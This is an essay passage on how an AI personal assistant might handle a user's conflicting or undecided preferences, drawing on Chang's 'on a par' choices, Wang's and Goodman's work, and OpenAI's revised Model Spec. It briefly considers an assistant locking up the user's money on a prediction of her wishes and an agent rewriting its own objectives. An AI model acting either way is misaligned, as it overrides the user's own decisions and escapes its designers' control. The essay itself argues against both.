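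If Hannah's confirmation completely settled what she wants, her answers on Sunday and Tuesday would both be correct, even though they contradict each other. This is a problem for the reply that her answer can't be wrong because what she wants depends partly on what she confirms when asked. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how AI agents should respond when a user's preferences seem to have changed, comes close to that reply. Much like the calculation above, it models a question as having a fixed penalty and returning an answer that may be mistaken. But it also defines the correct answer partly by what the user confirms, and acknowledges that the model is therefore no evidence of how accurate real answers are.

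It would be better for the assistant to ask her for a rule. Her answer to "Do you want to save or order tonight?" would tend to depend on her mood, but she might give the same answer on both days to "When you're behind on the Japan money, should I mention it before you order?" She may have a firm opinion about reminders even if she doesn't know how much she wants to go to Japan. A rule is also more useful because it covers many evenings.

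Her corrections depend on her mood as well. If she takes £16 out of savings at eight on Tuesday, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she has given up on Japan. It can let her have the money and leave the other £184 where it is.

### Choices with no better option

There may be no fact about what Hannah would reasonably choose. So far the assistant has assumed that there is one it doesn't know, with a 60 per cent chance of being "save". Suppose she compares a year of cooking followed by Japan with a year of easy evenings, on a free afternoon with all the figures in front of her, and finds neither better. The two aren't equal either, because £50 off the flight wouldn't settle it, just as a penny off wouldn't have settled Sugden's choice about the sweet drink.

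Philosophers call this a hard choice, and the £50 discount is an example of the small improvement test. A choice can be hard in this sense without being important. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains the idea with an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but she still wouldn't find it tastier than the sorbet, so the plain pie and the sorbet weren't equally tasty. More information wouldn't help, because she has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to her. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

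This is a problem for anyone inferring preferences from choices. If the two desserts are on a par, the woman's taking the pie doesn't show that she likes it at least as much as the sorbet, or that she would certainly take pie with cream over sorbet. An observer who assumes complete preferences will draw both conclusions.

A minority of philosophers deny that hard choices exist in this sense. They think there is always a right answer and that people just don't know it. If they are correct, the assistant's 0.6 makes sense. Otherwise the calculation is mistaken, because neither saving nor ordering is the wrong action that loses 10. The assistant could still do wrong by quietly making a decision that was Hannah's to make.

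### Can AI agents recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can neither identify hard choices nor properly resolve them. Wang uses the term "incommensurable" for options when neither is better and they aren't equal. (Goodman uses the word differently, for options that share no unit of measurement, which can still be easy to rank.)

The argument about identification starts from the fact that most decision-making systems optimise. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the scores. One total can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so the system can't represent a hard choice. Another method, Pareto optimisation, lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Choosing between the listed options may be hard, but it may also be easy. Wang's example is a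 choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is better on one objective, so both options are on the list, though nobody would find the choice hard. A 50–50 split between two actions doesn't identify a hard choice either, because the system might be uncertain or the actions might be equally good.

Wang suggests a possible remedy, in which the agent contains several scoring rules with slightly different weights and has a preference only when they all agree. Suppose saving scores 8 for adventure and 2 for comfort, and ordering scores 2 and 7. Three acceptable ways of weighting adventure against comfort give these totals:

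| Weight on adventure | Saving | Ordering | Saving for a slightly better trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

The rules disagree about whether to save, so the agent treats the choice as hard. They still disagree when the trip scores 9 for adventure instead of 8, as the small improvement test requires. If it scored 10, all three would favour saving. This looks workable, but someone has to decide which weights are acceptable. If a designer dropped the 0.4 row, the agent would no longer treat the choice as hard, even though nothing about Hannah had changed. An admissible set of rankings has the same weakness.

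The argument is less convincing for assistants built on language models, as Hannah's presumably is. Wang grants that a language model can call a choice hard, but says it is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text rather than weighing real options. That is difficult to accept about a system that can move her £200. The assistant also only needs to recognise that Hannah finds the choice hard, even if it doesn't find the choice hard itself. It could use the small improvement test by asking her whether £50 off the flight would settle the matter.

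Wang doubts that models could learn to predict which choices people find hard. Records of behaviour don't show whether someone preferred an option, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it by thinking about it, and most people couldn't reliably tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty in a survey. These are good reasons to doubt large datasets, but an assistant talking with one person can ask follow-up questions. A more serious difficulty for Hannah's assistant is that Hannah's mood could change between questions, so that she seems to fail the test for reasons unrelated to parity.

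### Resolving it, or giving it back

According to Wang, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference by thinking it through. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying home to look after his mother. Tossing a coin would have given him a decision but no preference. By deliberating, he could become someone who puts the fight or his mother first. Chang similarly holds that when people's other reasons run out, they can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it.

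Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their own objectives as people do, so they can't settle a choice that way. Some systems adjust their reward functions, but only within limits that human designers set. An agent that could freely change its objectives might also change them in ways that people wouldn't want. The remaining options are to pick at random or to hand the choice to a person.

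Picking at random is fine for small decisions. If Hannah wants noodles and two equally good shops are open, the assistant can choose either. Random choice seems wrong for the decision about Japan, since she could reasonably be annoyed if her assistant had tossed a coin to make it.

Giving the AI the power to resolve hard choices wouldn't help Hannah much either. If her assistant thought deeply and came to care more about Japan than about easy evenings, she still wouldn't have a preference of her own. Whether the machine can resolve the choice is a serious question for a system that runs a hospital's organ allocation, but a personal assistant needs the user's own preference, which only the user can form.

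This supports giving the choice back to Hannah, as Chang recommends. Goodman likewise concludes that there are choices AI should not resolve. Wang objects that this is often impractical, because a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passenger about every trade-off between safety and comfort. That is true of cars, but the assistant would only need to ask Hannah once a month, on payday, and it can reach her by phone.

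Giving back a choice is different from asking a clarifying question. A clarifying question assumes that she already has an answer, which she might report incorrectly. When the assistant gives a choice back, it tells her that nothing it knows favours either option, and she may need a week to decide. Her answer then can't be an inaccurate report, because she isn't reporting a preference she already had. She could still decide badly, for instance by deciding at eight on Tuesday, so the assistant should raise the choice when she has time to think and show her the £4,800 a year next to the price of the trip.

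Hannah asked for help so that she wouldn't have to think about money, so she would be right to get rid of an assistant that gave the choice back to her every evening. It could ask her once for a monthly delivery limit, apply it, and come back to it in three months or whenever she wants. Until she decides, it can keep the £200 in the account she can withdraw from. Waiting works less well when there is a deadline, such as when a cheap non-refundable flight goes off sale at midnight while she is asleep. If the assistant did nothing, she would miss the fare, but buying the ticket would commit most of a year's savings to a trip she hasn't chosen.

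### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what she values.

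So the assistant should aim for what matters to Hannah, and her instructions are normally the best evidence of that. Her history is also evidence. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section on past conversations and memories, under which OpenAI's model, GPT, should adjust to this context without generalising too far from it or overriding the details of a request. Twenty-five deliveries a month would be a reason to expect her to want delivery again, but not a reason to ignore what she said about Japan.

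In the same document, OpenAI also wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. Its example is an angry email that someone might later regret sending. GPT can raise such points, and should check with the user when it expects she might not endorse her request on reflection. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells GPT not to treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". So GPT could show Hannah the £4,800 figure, but it couldn't lock up her money just because it predicts the figure would change her mind.

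This is close to giving the choice back, and it avoids the worst mistakes of an assistant that acts on a simulation of someone's future wishes. But it doesn't resolve Hannah's case, because the conflict is between two of her own instructions. On Sunday she told the assistant to manage her budget so she could go to Japan, and on Tuesday she told it to order noodles. The natural reading is that the assistant should mention the trip and then place the order. If she had asked it on Sunday to refuse such orders, it would be less clear which instruction better shows what she values.

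Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Hannah could therefore ask for a stricter assistant, though presumably she could change it back at eight o'clock. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several principles already support the answers to many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be someone who is saving for Japan but orders noodles for the fourth night in a row.
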